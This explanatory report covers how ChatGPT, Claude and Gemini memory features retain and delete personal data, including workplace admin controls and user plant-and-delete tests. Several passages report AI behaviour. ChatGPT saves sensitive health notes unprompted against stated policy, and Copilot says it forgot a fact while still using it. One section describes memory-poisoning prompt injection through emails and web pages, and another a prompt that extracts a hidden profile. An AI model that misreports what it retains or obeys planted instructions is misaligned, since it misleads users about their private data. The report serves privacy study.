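The woman mentioned her diabetes on 3 March 2026, when Claude still wrote a daily summary. Anthropic had designed that system for work and meant it to avoid sensitive topics, so the diagnosis probably never entered her summary. But a phrase such as "plans low-sugar meals" may have carried over when Anthropic later moved users to the new design. She can check by reading her topics once.

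Suppose first that she leaves sensitive topics off. On 9 September she opens a new chat and asks what she could bake for a birthday. Claude has no memory entry about diabetes, so it suggests an ordinary sponge cake. But the March chat is still in her history. If she has a paid plan and asks for a dessert to go with the dinners they planned in March, Claude can search for that chat and read what she wrote about the diagnosis.

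To remove it, she deletes the March chat and any other chat that mentions her condition. Claude can then no longer find it, and Anthropic should delete its stored copy within 30 days unless one of the exceptions applies. If she only turns off search, Claude stops finding the chat but Anthropic keeps it.

Now suppose she turned sensitive topics on at the end of August. The March chat still produces no entry, because the setting doesn't apply to earlier chats. But in the September chat she explains that the cake has to suit a diabetic, and she sees a notice that Claude has saved this. If she later deletes both chats, the entry remains and Claude keeps suggesting desserts with less sugar. If she deletes only the entry, both chats can still be searched.

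So she has to delete both the chats and the entry. The order matters less than in ChatGPT, since Anthropic describes no background process that rereads old chats, but she shouldn't ask Claude about her March dinners between the two deletions. To remove the entry, she can edit the topic or turn off the sensitive-topics setting, though the second option would also remove any other sensitive facts she wanted Claude to keep, such as a religious rule about food.

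Either method could miss a note about counting carbohydrates, which Claude may have filed as a cooking preference, so she has to look for that note herself.

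## Gemini: memory drawn from saved activity and connected apps

Gemini draws its memory from Gemini Apps Activity, Google's stored record of a user's chats, and uses it to generate what Google calls personalised insights. To stop Gemini from using information in a past chat, a user has to delete that chat, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) as of 26 October. Deleting a chat had the same effect in Claude until July 2026.

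On 5 May, the only way Google offered to remove something Gemini had inferred from a conversation was to delete the chat. On 10 August, the notice's contents list still had no entry for a memory summary. Google had added that entry by late October, and users with access to the summary can now edit what Gemini has inferred without deleting the chat.

### Editing the memory summary

Gemini's memory summary sorts details into categories such as background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. In *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, Keverenge (2026) found it under Settings > Personal Intelligence > Memory summary, along with a history of changes. Users can edit the text or type a request into a box labelled "Add or remove details".

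Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, tried the box in November. She had told Gemini about her two cats in Afrikaans, and the fact appeared in her summary in English. She typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats." Gemini could then no longer tell her how many cats she had, but it recalled that she had changed her summary about cats.

A trace of the removal hardly matters for a note about cats, but it could defeat the purpose of removing a note about a medical condition. A record that someone removed a note about her diabetes discloses the diabetes. Chakraborty and colleagues count such traces when they judge a deletion. Ellis describes only one removal, so it isn't clear how long the trace lasts or whether editing the text directly would avoid it.

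It is also unclear whether a removed detail can return from the chat it came from. Ellis doesn't mention deleting her Afrikaans chat, so the removal may have worked while the chat still existed, at least for as long as she tested it. Google still tells users to delete the chat, and it is safer to do that as well as remove the detail.

Officially, the summary is for adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan. They must use English and turn on both Memory and Keep activity, the setting that saves chats. But Keverenge and Ellis each opened it on Gemini's website with free accounts outside the United States. Users without the summary can ask Gemini what it remembers, although Ellis found the answers inconsistent and often incomplete.

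Older guides may use different names for these settings. Google renamed the "past chats" feature to "memory" in March 2026, and the menu once called "Personal context" is now "Personal Intelligence".

### Instructions and saved info

Gemini keeps a separate list of things the user has deliberately entered, which Google calls instructions or, in some regions, saved info. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an undated page that uses the older menu names, gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car." The user can add entries in the settings or during a chat, and can edit or delete them individually.

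As of October 2026, Google keeps these instructions until the user deletes them. If the woman with the diabetes diagnosis added "I'm diabetic" to the list in March, the entry will probably remain even after she deletes every chat that mentions her diabetes. When Gemini uses an entry, it usually lists "Your saved info" among the sources below its reply, though Google warns that this label is sometimes wrong.

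Google is also working on a page for text and images that users have explicitly asked Gemini to remember. Oberoi and AssembleDebug opened an unfinished version called "Remembered items" in October (*Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember*, 2026).

### What Keep activity controls

The "Keep activity" setting, which is on by default for adults, determines whether new chats are saved to Gemini Apps Activity. Google deletes saved activity after 18 months unless users choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Users can also delete a single item, a day's activity, a range of dates or everything.

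With Keep activity off, new chats don't appear in the activity record, but Google still stores them with the account for 72 hours. It stores temporary chats for the same period, whatever the setting. Google uses the last 24 hours of the conversation as context for replies and keeps the rest partly in case a system fails. OpenAI and Anthropic may keep their equivalents of temporary chats for 30 days.

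Sending feedback can lead Google to keep chats much longer. If a user with Keep activity off rates a reply or reports a problem, Google collects the feedback and the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. If reviewers read this material, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from her account.

Turning off Keep activity doesn't delete earlier chats. To delete them too, users have to choose "Turn off and delete activity" instead of "Turn off", according to Google's instructions of July 2026. With the setting off, they also can't use Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Photos, Maps and several other services through Gemini. Someone who needs those connections could leave the setting on and choose automatic deletion after three months, though Google may then use their chats for training and human review.

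If a user later turns the setting back on, Gemini regains access to the apps she had connected before. If she doesn't want that, she has to disconnect them separately.

Administrators control these settings on work and school accounts, and users of those accounts couldn't delete chats themselves as of March 2026, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*.

### Human review and the three-year copy

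Google has human reviewers read some chats, judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones that Google uses to improve its models. Some reviewers work for outside companies, and Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to them. Google doesn't give the same assurance about reviewers on its own staff.

Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. It says chats reviewed by outside companies "aren't connected" to her account, which gives her some privacy but also means she can't delete the reviewed copies.

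A deletion request made through Gemini therefore covers the chats in a user's activity but not any reviewed copies. Google doesn't disclose what share of chats it reviews, and the notice describes no way for users to find out whether theirs were reviewed.

Google may keep related data with the copy, such as her language, device type and location. It generalises the location saved with her activity to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. The area alone wouldn't identify her, but details in the chat might.

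Users can keep future chats out of the reviews that improve Google's services by turning off Keep activity or using temporary chats. Reviewers may still read these chats to protect Google, its users and the public. The notice doesn't exempt chats reviewed for that reason from the three-year retention rule, so a temporary chat may occasionally be kept well beyond the usual 72 hours.

### What else outlasts a deleted chat

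Several other records survive when a user deletes her Gemini activity. The table lists them as Google described them in July and October 2026.

| What remains | Where the user can remove it |
|---|---|
| Public link to a chat she shared | Her list of public links |
| A Gem (a customised version of Gemini) and its instructions | The Gems manager |
| Files and code from tasks Gemini carried out on a remote computer | Task settings |
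| Source files in a notebook | Gemini Notebook |
| Information Gemini passed to another app | That app, under its own rules |
| Information about how often she uses Gemini | Nowhere, short of deleting her Google account |

The public link is probably the easiest to overlook. If the woman shared her March dinner plan with her sister by public link, the link stays up after she deletes the chat.

Gemini can carry out longer jobs on a remote computer, where it saves text files and code. These task files are less visible, and Google warns that they may include sensitive data from connected apps. For example, a recurring meal-planning task could leave a file that mentions low-sugar recipes. Deleting activity or turning off Keep activity doesn't remove these files.

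### Why connected apps require two deletions

In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) announced a feature that lets Gemini combine information from Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. It started as a US test in January 2026. In March, Google still limited it to US adults who had a paid plan and used Gemini in English.

Google told users in March that to remove something Gemini has learned from one of these apps, they need to delete every chat that contains the information and also disconnect the app. Gemini can still find the information in any of those chats that remain, and can read it in the app again if the app is still connected.

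Gmail, Calendar and Drive share one switch, labelled Google Workspace even in personal accounts, so the woman in the example can't disconnect her email and keep her calendar connected. A separate switch covers Search, Maps and Shopping. She might overlook it, but a search for metformin's side effects could point to the diagnosis almost as clearly as a letter from the clinic.

She could instead delete the clinic's email from Gmail. Google warns that such a change may take days to affect Gemini, so Gemini may still use the email in its answers until then. Google doesn't explain the delay, but it suggests that Gemini relies partly on information prepared in advance from these apps rather than checking the mailbox each time.

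Google wrote the two-step instructions before it introduced the memory summary. According to Ellis, the summary also includes details from connected apps, so users should check it after disconnecting an app. Google's October notice doesn't specify whether disconnecting an app removes the details that came from it.

Users can also turn off Personal Intelligence for a single chat. Gemini then answers without using past chats, instructions or connected apps. But Google still saves that chat, and Gemini can use it to personalise other chats. To prevent this, users have to start a temporary chat.

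### Memories imported from another assistant

Gemini can also copy information from a competing assistant. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) introduced two ways to do this on 26 March. The user can paste a prompt from Google into the other assistant, which summarizes what it has stored about her, and then paste that summary into Gemini. She can also upload a ZIP file of her full chat history.

These tools weren't available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland at first. Google later brought them to the UK, along with Memory, which is on by default (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*).

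Imported information becomes part of the user's Gemini activity, and Google may use it, like her other chats, to train models. She can delete imported chats one at a time or delete everything imported from one ZIP file at once.

Deleting a chat from ChatGPT doesn't delete the copy imported into Gemini, or vice versa. If the woman imported her ChatGPT history in July and deletes the March chat from ChatGPT in December, Gemini still has the conversation. The ZIP file may also still be in her downloads folder, and deleting the chat from either service won't remove it from that file or from any Gemini data she has downloaded from Google.

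To get the summary she copied, she asked ChatGPT to list what it had stored about her. Unless she used a temporary chat, the request and reply stay in her ChatGPT history as one more record. That chat may now contain the diagnosis along with her home town and her sister's name. She may never notice it, because she has moved to Gemini and may not open ChatGPT again.

### Tracing the diagnosis

The woman in Leeds described her diagnosis on 3 March 2026, when Keep activity was on by default. Memory became available in the United Kingdom later, but Gemini may still use the March chat, because it draws on the chats in her activity and Google doesn't exclude older ones.

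On 9 September she asks Gemini what she could bake for a birthday. With Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from her chats, and the October notice doesn't describe a separate health switch like Claude's. Woodward wrote in January that Gemini is meant to avoid proactive assumptions about health, though it will discuss the subject if the user raises it. Gemini might therefore suggest either a low-sugar cake or an ordinary sponge.

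9to5Google (2026) reported in June that Gemini Live, the spoken version of the assistant, can now use memories in the United States. Google's examples of what it might remember include dietary preferences.

If she does nothing, Google automatically deletes the March chat in early September 2027. But if Gemini mentioned her diabetes in its reply about the cake, the cake chat keeps that information until March 2028. Every new chat that repeats the diagnosis keeps it for another 18 months, so automatic deletion may never remove a fact that comes up regularly.

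Suppose she decides on 1 December 2026 to remove it. She disconnects Google Workspace and Search services, then deletes the March and September chats and any others that point to her condition, including imported ones. She also removes "I'm diabetic" from her instructions and checks her public links and task files.

She then opens Gemini's website to see whether she has the memory summary, even though Google doesn't officially offer it in Britain. If the summary still mentions diabetes, she could wait a few days before editing it, because the entry may disappear now that its sources are gone. She would then avoid leaving a record that she removed something about diabetes. If the entry is still there after a week or so, she has to edit the summary.

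Under its general retention policy, Google finishes erasing the deleted chats from its storage systems by about the start of February 2027, but encrypted backups may hold them until June. If a reviewer read the March chat in April 2026, Google may keep the reviewed copy until spring 2029.

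## What outside tests found about hidden and leftover memories

Most of the evidence so far has come from the companies' own help pages. Outsiders can't inspect the companies' servers, but they can ask an assistant to print the text it has received about a user and read the records users export from their accounts. A few have deleted a fact and then checked whether the assistant still used it. Nearly all of this work concerns ChatGPT.

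### A profile that the settings page didn't show

In April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all past chats. Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, described uploading a photo of his dog after this change and asking ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume, but also a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned the town before.

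He then used a prompt that another user, Wyatt Walls, had shared. It asked ChatGPT to print everything under four headings in its input, word for word. ChatGPT returned a long description of his programming work, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans, often with the months in which he had discussed them. It also gave statistics he had never typed, including that his account was 237 weeks old and that 30 of his last 121 messages counted as "good interaction quality" and 9 as bad.

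The analysis on Embrace The Red convinced Willison that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of his old chats, updated it often and put it into the input of every new chat. He had assumed that ChatGPT searched the old chats when it needed them. The settings page listed only the older saved memories, which he could read and delete one by one. The only options he found for the summary were to turn the feature off or to archive any conversation he didn't want it to use. Archiving may no longer work, since OpenAI now tells users to check archived chats as well.

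A model asked to repeat its input can make things up, and Willison had no official copy to check the output against. But ChatGPT would have had trouble guessing his exact account age, and the sign suggests that something from his earlier chats was influencing its replies. The memory summary that OpenAI introduced in June 2026 shows users some of what such a profile contains, although the company says the summary is incomplete. Someone could repeat Willison's test on the new system and compare the result with the summary on the settings page.

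### What ChatGPT wrote down about real users

Exported account data allow larger studies, at least of saved memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested copies of their records under European data protection law and donated them. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (Garimella) used a larger set of donations from India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied health information in donations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

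| | Dash and colleagues | Garimella | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one saved memory | 65 | 766 | 766 |
| Records analysed | 2,050 | 12,112 | 7,051 |
| Share that users had asked for | 4.1% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The last two studies almost certainly used the same donations, so they aren't independent evidence. Zaman and Hoque probably have fewer records because they grouped the memories by conversation.

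Dash and colleagues, like Zaman and Hoque, identified requests by searching the user's message for words such as "remember" or "store". This method can miss a request phrased in other words, or count a casual "note that" as a request. An error of a few percentage points either way would hardly change the finding that ChatGPT wrote nearly all of these notes without being asked.

Zaman and Hoque see a conflict with OpenAI's assurance that users control what ChatGPT remembers. That seems too strong, because OpenAI also said in the same documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. The evidence about sensitive data is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statements. In January 2026 OpenAI still said in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively. Dash and colleagues found personal data of any kind in 28% of the notes,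 and 7% contained data in categories specially protected by European law, such as health, religion or political views. Health information appeared in the notes of 35% of participants.

These percentages are rough because GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on average in a sample of 100 notes. The 41% figure for health information in Zaman and Hoque's records needs even more care. More than three fifths of those records fell into a category for age, gender or occupation. Symptoms and stigmatised conditions, such as addiction or mental illness, accounted for 260 of the 7,051 records, or just under 4%.

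About 65% of the notes in Garimella's analysis held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But 23 contained medical details, sometimes including drugs and doses, and two contained working credentials that users had pasted in while asking for help. Another 703 notes identified someone other than the user, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. If the woman with the diabetes diagnosis tells ChatGPT that her sister has it too, her sister can't check whether ChatGPT saved that information or delete it. Garimella calls his analysis a first pass. He used an AI model to label the notes, and the whole project took a few hours.

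### Where the notes came from

Some notes went beyond what the user had said. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each note with the user's messages and earlier notes. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but he could have been choosing music for a friend. The true share of unsupported notes may be lower than 4%, because GPT-4o couldn't see uploaded files. For example, it marked one user's name as unsupported when the name had probably come from an attached CV.

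The comparison also suggests old notes may influence new ones. On average, 70% of a note's words appeared in the same conversation, including notes saved earlier in it. The share rose to 84% when the researchers added notes from the user's other conversations to the comparison. Some of that increase is inevitable because a longer text contains more words to match. But if ChatGPT builds new notes on old ones, a user who deletes the first note about her diagnosis may still have a later note that repeats it.

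The researchers found the notes inside the exported chats, where ChatGPT's message to its memory tool is stored near the remark that prompted it. So a user who deletes a note from the settings page but keeps the chat probably leaves a copy of the note's text in the chat's record. The studies may therefore have counted notes that users had already deleted.

All three studies cover the older saved memories. They don't measure the profile Willison extracted or the system OpenAI launched in June 2026, and there seems to be no comparable study of Claude or Gemini.

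### Notes planted by someone else

Assistants also read text that the user didn't write, such as web pages, shared documents and emails. If that text contains an instruction to remember something, the model may follow it and save a false note, which can affect later chats on unrelated subjects. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *What should AI forget?* that researchers have demonstrated attacks on lasting memory and that such attacks have also worked on products in use. Embrace The Red hacked the tool that writes ChatGPT's saved memories before publishing its 2025 analysis.

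A user who can read a list of saved notes may notice a planted one, such as an untrue statement about herself or an instruction she never gave about how ChatGPT should answer. The fact that she didn't ask for a note doesn't show that it was planted, since ChatGPT saved nearly all of them without being asked. A false claim is harder to find in a summary that the system keeps rewriting, because it may sit in the middle of an otherwise accurate paragraph or not be displayed at all.

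She also can't count on a warning when ChatGPT saves something. In Zaman and Hoque's trials, the "memory updated" notice didn't always appear, though they give no figures. Reading the list now and then is safer. If she finds a planted note, she should also delete the chat in which the assistant read the outside text, because the instruction may still be there.

### What users think deletion does

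Many users expect deletion to be faster and more thorough than it is. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the United Kingdom who used an AI assistant at least once a month. The researchers showed them a mock settings page and asked what would happen, and when, if they deleted all their chats. Almost all expected permanent deletion within a few days, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all allow themselves more time.

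Almost half of the participants also expected that deleting their chat history would make the model lose what it had learned from their chats, either immediately or within days. 36% thought opting out of training would remove what the model had already learned. Neither deleting chats nor opting out changes the weights of an existing model. Only 31% of the participants had ever deleted their chat history, so many were guessing about what deletion does.

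Some people don't know there is anything to delete. Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 users for *Understanding Users’ Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM’s RAG-based Memory* (2025). A substantial group believed that an assistant's memory lasted only as long as one conversation, and some started new chats to reset it. Others thought memory was part of the model's training data, and many admitted they didn't understand it. For *AI Never Forgets* (2026), Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, most of whom were unpleasantly surprised by what it remembered about them.

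These beliefs affect what people are willing to type. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) studied people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. About a third of the participants (116) said that privacy controls let them disclose more, and more honestly. They mentioned deletion in particular. If some of them share the expectations in Malki's survey, they are confiding in an assistant partly because they expect something that no company has promised.

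Xu and colleagues asked 146 people in the United States about times they had wanted an AI assistant to forget something, and collected 179 incidents. They recruited only people with this experience, so the study doesn't show how common it is. Some participants had deleted the information repeatedly and still didn't know whether it was "truly gone". Others had done nothing because they didn't know what would work.

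Several participants had shared more than they intended while they were upset, short of sleep or drunk. People in that state are unlikely to think of opening a temporary chat first. The researchers built a prototype, FENCE, that avoids this problem. Users choose categories such as health once, and FENCE then keeps any conversation in those categories out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours unless they change the setting. Fifteen people who tried it found it clearer and more trustworthy than ordinary memory controls, but each session lasted only about an hour.

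### Tests that delete a fact and then look for it

Few people have published tests of whether commercial assistants still use information after it is deleted. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) reports testing three products this way in August 2026.

She told ChatGPT a fact, then asked it to forget that fact, but the fact came up again in the next interaction. She also removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot said it wouldn't retain the information, but referred to it later because the chat still contained it.

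In a subtler test of Gemini, Ohrimenko wrote that she lived in Paris and asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. She then deleted every message containing the word "Paris", but the remaining replies still mentioned the Seine and the Louvre. When she asked for a job application paragraph that included her preferred city, Gemini wrote that she preferred Paris.

She published only one example for each product, and none of them followed the companies' full instructions. OpenAI, for instance, tells users to delete the chat too. The tests therefore don't show that a company broke its promises, but they do show that users can't rely on an assistant's message that it has forgotten something, and that searching a conversation for one keyword isn't enough. In another single trial, the journalist Ellis tried to remove her two cats from Gemini's summary, but the attempt left a trace of the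 removal.

Ohrimenko attributes the leftovers to replies building on earlier replies. Suppose the woman in Leeds mentions her diagnosis, and the assistant suggests low-sugar dinners. A week later it suggests a dessert to go with them. Even if the model no longer receives her original message, the dessert may reflect the diagnosis because the model still receives the dinner suggestions. Under Ohrimenko's definition, deleting a message means removing that message, every reply the model wrote with it in the input, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in the input, and so on.

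Following this strictly could delete most of a conversation, because assistants usually resend all earlier messages to the model. Ohrimenko's prototype, DeLLM, gives the model only the most relevant old messages and records which ones it used for each reply, so a deletion affects fewer replies.

To test it, she generated 100 fictional people with ten facts each and asked two small OpenAI models to forget one fact about each person. With the whole conversation in their input, the models still answered 96% and 98.5% of the questions about that fact correctly. With DeLLM, both scored 2.5%, close to the score of a model that had never received the fact. On another dataset, one model's score for the "forgotten" facts rose from 89% to 95% after the requests, possibly because each request repeated the fact.

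Ohrimenko also tried deleting every message similar in meaning to the unwanted fact. In a test on 20 of the fictional people, this matched DeLLM only after removing so many messages that the model could answer just 26% of questions about facts it was supposed to keep.

None of these percentages is a failure rate for ChatGPT or Gemini. Without DeLLM, the laboratory software treated a request to forget as just another message and deleted nothing. DeLLM tracks how the model's replies depend on earlier messages, but it doesn't link two messages that the user wrote separately. If a user deleted her diagnosis, DeLLM could leave her question about taking metformin with food.

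### A plant-and-delete test

None of these tests followed a deleted fact through a full 30-day deletion window. Users can run such a test themselves with invented facts, and the version below is for ChatGPT.

On day 0 she starts three ordinary chats and asks ChatGPT to remember one fact in each: she has a tortoise called Bramwick, her cousin repairs barometers in Ghent, and she takes xylophone lessons on Tuesdays. She will later delete everything about the tortoise, delete the memory of the cousin but keep that chat, and delete nothing about the xylophone lessons.

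Each time she checks, she types "List any pets, relatives and hobbies of mine that you know about," which mentions none of the planted facts. She asks in a personalized temporary chat, which can read her memories without adding to them, and repeats the question in two more such chats because replies vary.

| Day | What she does | How to read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks before deleting anything | All three facts should appear. If one is missing, ChatGPT may not have saved it |
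| 1 | Deletes the memories of the tortoise and the cousin, or corrects the summary, and asks again | A deleted fact that still appears probably comes from the old chat or from a profile she can't see |
| 2 | Deletes the tortoise chat and asks again | If Bramwick still appears, another copy is in use or the deletion hasn't taken effect |
| 7 and 14 | Reads her memories and asks again | If the cousin disappeared and has now come back, ChatGPT has probably rebuilt the memory from the chat she kept |
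| 33 | Asks again, then repeats the question in an ordinary chat | If Bramwick appears, ChatGPT is still using the fact 31 days after she deleted the chat, when the 30-day window has closed |

The detail about the cousin helps test whether a memory can return when the user deletes it but keeps the chat. OpenAI's help pages leave this unclear. The xylophone lessons are a control. If ChatGPT stops mentioning those too, its failure to mention the tortoise is little evidence that the deletion worked.

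She should record the results on paper, because if she keeps them in an email or an online document, a connected app could give the facts back to the assistant.

The test is harder to run on Claude, because an incognito chat doesn't use memory. The tester has to ask in ordinary chats, delete each one after reading the answer, and check her topics in case Claude has saved the fact again. With Gemini, she can also ask in ordinary chats and delete them. Google takes longer than a month to erase data, but its policy is to stop using a deleted item for personalisation immediately. If Gemini mentions a tortoise called Bramwick at any time from the day after the deletion, that would be worth reporting.

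ChatGPT is very unlikely to guess that name, so if it appears on day 33, she has strong evidence that some copy is still in use. If it doesn't appear, the product may still hold the fact but not have selected it for that reply. Questions typed into a chat also can't reveal what remains in the provider's logs, backups or reviewed samples, because the assistant doesn't draw on them for its answers. Her results on days 14 and 33 could be the same even if OpenAI erased its last copy of the tortoise chat on day 20.

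## Work accounts: what administrators can see, keep and delete

An employee who uses an assistant through her employer shares control of her data with an administrator, whom Anthropic and OpenAI also call an owner. The administrator decides whether memory is available, and can often export chats or set how long they are kept. In Claude and ChatGPT, the employee can still delete her own chats, but this affects only what the provider stores. Any copy the organisation has already downloaded to its own archive stays there until the organisation deletes it.

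Suppose the woman in Leeds also uses an AI assistant at work. On 12 November 2026 she asks it to help her write to her manager about taking breaks to check her blood sugar. Whether her employer can read that chat later depends on the product and on whether anyone exported the chat before she deleted it.

### Claude: owners can export memories they can't open

As of late August 2026, memory was off by default on Anthropic's two plans for organisations, Team and Enterprise. Once an owner turned it on for the organisation, members managed their own settings. Under the older design, memory was on for Enterprise members unless an owner disabled it, and Team owners had no organisation-wide switch.

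Sensitive topics have a separate switch, which is also off by default. Claude can save a note about the woman's diabetes only if an owner allows both memory and sensitive topics and the woman opts in.

Owners can't read or edit a member's memories in Claude, but Anthropic includes them in the organisation's data exports. According to Anthropic's *Export your organization's data*, only the Primary Owner, who has overall charge of the organisation's accounts, can request an export. Anthropic then emails a download link that works for 24 hours. A manager therefore can't casually browse a colleague's memories, but the organisation can still obtain them for a formal investigation.

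If an owner turns memory off for the organisation, Anthropic immediately and permanently deletes every member's entries. Members can pause their own memory and keep their entries, but Anthropic describes no such option for the whole organisation. An owner who turned memory off for a week to review the company's privacy rules would therefore erase everyone's entries, including months of project details.

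### Why an incognito chat can last longer at work

In a work account, an incognito chat may be a worse place for a private question than an ordinary chat, though it is a sensible one in a personal account.

Anthropic includes incognito chats in an organisation's exports and keeps them for at least 30 days under the organisation's retention rules. A spokesperson also told VentureBeat that the minimum was 30 days when Anthropic launched memory for organisations in 2025. Employees can't reopen an incognito chat after closing it, so they apparently can't delete it. They can delete ordinary chats, and Anthropic leaves deleted messages out of exports started afterwards.

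If the woman asks about her breaks in an ordinary chat and deletes it the same afternoon, her employer's export the next day shouldn't contain her question. If she asks in an incognito chat, the export should contain it, even though the chat doesn't appear in her own history.

### How long Claude keeps workplace chats

On Enterprise plans, Anthropic keeps chats indefinitely unless an owner sets a retention period, which must be at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* says the period starts from the latest activity in the chat, which includes opening it.

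With a 30-day period, the chat of 12 November becomes due for deletion after 12 December. But if the woman opens it on 10 December to see whether it is still there, it stays until at least 9 January. Someone who keeps checking an old chat could prevent its deletion for years.

Projects have their own retention period, which overrides the one for chats. Anthropic keeps projects indefinitely by default, so if an owner sets only a 30-day period for chats, it doesn't apply to chats inside projects. An employee who moves an old chat into a project may cause it to be kept longer without realizing it.

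In work accounts too, memory entries can outlast the chats they came from. A company might set a 30-day retention period believing it holds nothing older than a month, while memory entries from deleted chats remain in use. Some retention rules now cover memory, so an owner has to check whether the organisation's do.

A shorter retention period takes effect as soon as the owner saves the change. Anthropic then schedules everything older than the new period for permanent deletion. This can take a few days, but Anthropic warns owners not to rely on that delay to reverse the decision.

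### What Claude's logs record about a deleted chat

Enterprise customers can also use Claude's Compliance API to let their own software retrieve or delete employees' chats and files, for example when lawyers collect evidence or a security team looks for leaked data. An owner has to create a special access key first.

When an employee deletes a Claude chat, its messages and attached files disappear from the Compliance API. The API still lists the chat, with an empty title and the time of deletion, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*. The employer can therefore see that the employee had a chat and when they deleted it, but not what it was about. If the organisation deletes the chat through the Compliance API instead, the listing disappears as well.

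A separate Activity Feed records who did what and when. Anthropic's reference page *Consultar actividades de cumplimiento* lists 592 types of event, including creating, viewing and deleting a chat. Anthropic keeps these records for six years, but according to its *Compliance API FAQ*, they don't contain the text of messages. Recording starts only when the organisation first enables the interface, and Anthropic doesn't add earlier events.

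Six years is long enough for a deletion to matter in a dispute. If the woman deleted forty chats on the evening before a disciplinary meeting, her employer could still show in 2031 that she had done so. It could not recover the chats from Anthropic, and she might have had an innocent reason for deleting them.

Anthropic's logs record when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation, but not when a member edits an entry. An investigator who finds no mention of diabetes in a member's exported memories therefore can't tell from the logs whether Claude never saved it or the member removed it. The logs do record when a user updates or deletes the private memory that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, stores on Anthropic's servers.

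Each request to the Compliance API is itself logged, along with the access key that made it, according to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*. An organisation can review this log to find out which program has been reading its employees' chats, but employees don't see the log unless someone shows it to them.

### Workplace copies that deleting a chat doesn't reach

Some of an employee's work with Claude, such as Cowork tasks and Claude Code sessions run on her own computer, never appears in her chat history. If she has signed in with her Enterprise account, Anthropic still captures her requests and Claude's answers when they reach its servers, along with text that Claude reads from her files. It keeps these transcripts for six years unless an owner of the organisation has set a different retention period. Anthropic's table of who controls each kind of record lists Anthropic and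 the organisation for these transcripts, not the employee.

Claude Tag is a version of Claude that works inside the messaging service Slack. During its beta test, Anthropic applies no automatic retention period to Claude Tag's transcripts or memory, and the organisation's own retention setting doesn't cover them. If an employee deletes a Slack message that Claude has already read, the message stays in Claude's transcript.

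An organisation may also collect messages before Claude answers them. Anthropic's *Compliance API* mentions a feature called inference hooks, which sends each prompt it covers to the organisation's security server so that the server can block it. The organisation decides whether that server keeps copies, and an employee's deletions in Claude will not affect them.

Private chats can also reach an employer through account migration. The list of logged events includes the migration of a member's personal Claude account into the organisation, which Anthropic describes as moving the account's conversations, projects and files. If the woman migrated the account in which she mentioned her diagnosis in March, the chat about her week of dinners would become part of her employer's data. She should delete anything private before the migration begins.

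### ChatGPT: who can read and keep an employee's chats

OpenAI's plans for organisations include ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, and by default it doesn't train models on content from any of them. Administrators' controls differ between plans. In January 2026, OpenAI promised Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu customers control over how long it keeps their data, but did not include Business customers.

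OpenAI changed its wording on 28 May. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the two versions. Under the old one, only users could view their own conversations within the organisation, and each user controlled whether OpenAI kept them. Under the new one, administrators can "view, access, export, and delete" users' conversations and control how long OpenAI keeps the workspace's data.

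ConductAtlas doesn't name the plan, but it was probably Business, because OpenAI already let administrators set retention on the other plans. Someone who joined a small company's workspace in April could have read that only she would see her chats, but by June that was no longer true.

OpenAI had promised to remove deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. The same change also lets it keep them longer when this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

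Owners of ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces can set a retention period of 90 days or more, according to OpenAI training material. If they don't, ChatGPT keeps chats until the user deletes them. OpenAI warns that a shorter period leaves ChatGPT with fewer old chats to draw on, so retention rules also limit its memory. The retention period also applies to files that employees save to Library, though OpenAI may keep them in backups for another 30 days.

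### Memory permissions and departing employees

Administrators can allow memory for some roles and not others. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a permission called "Use shared memory" and, nested under it, another called "Use improved memory". The page is undated but covers the system launched in June. A company could, for example, give its designers both permissions but withhold them from staff who handle complaints about colleagues.

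Anthropic says that switching memory off for an organisation erases everyone's entries. OpenAI's guide doesn't state what happens to saved memories when an administrator withdraws the memory permission, so an employee who wants hers gone is safer deleting them while she still has the controls.

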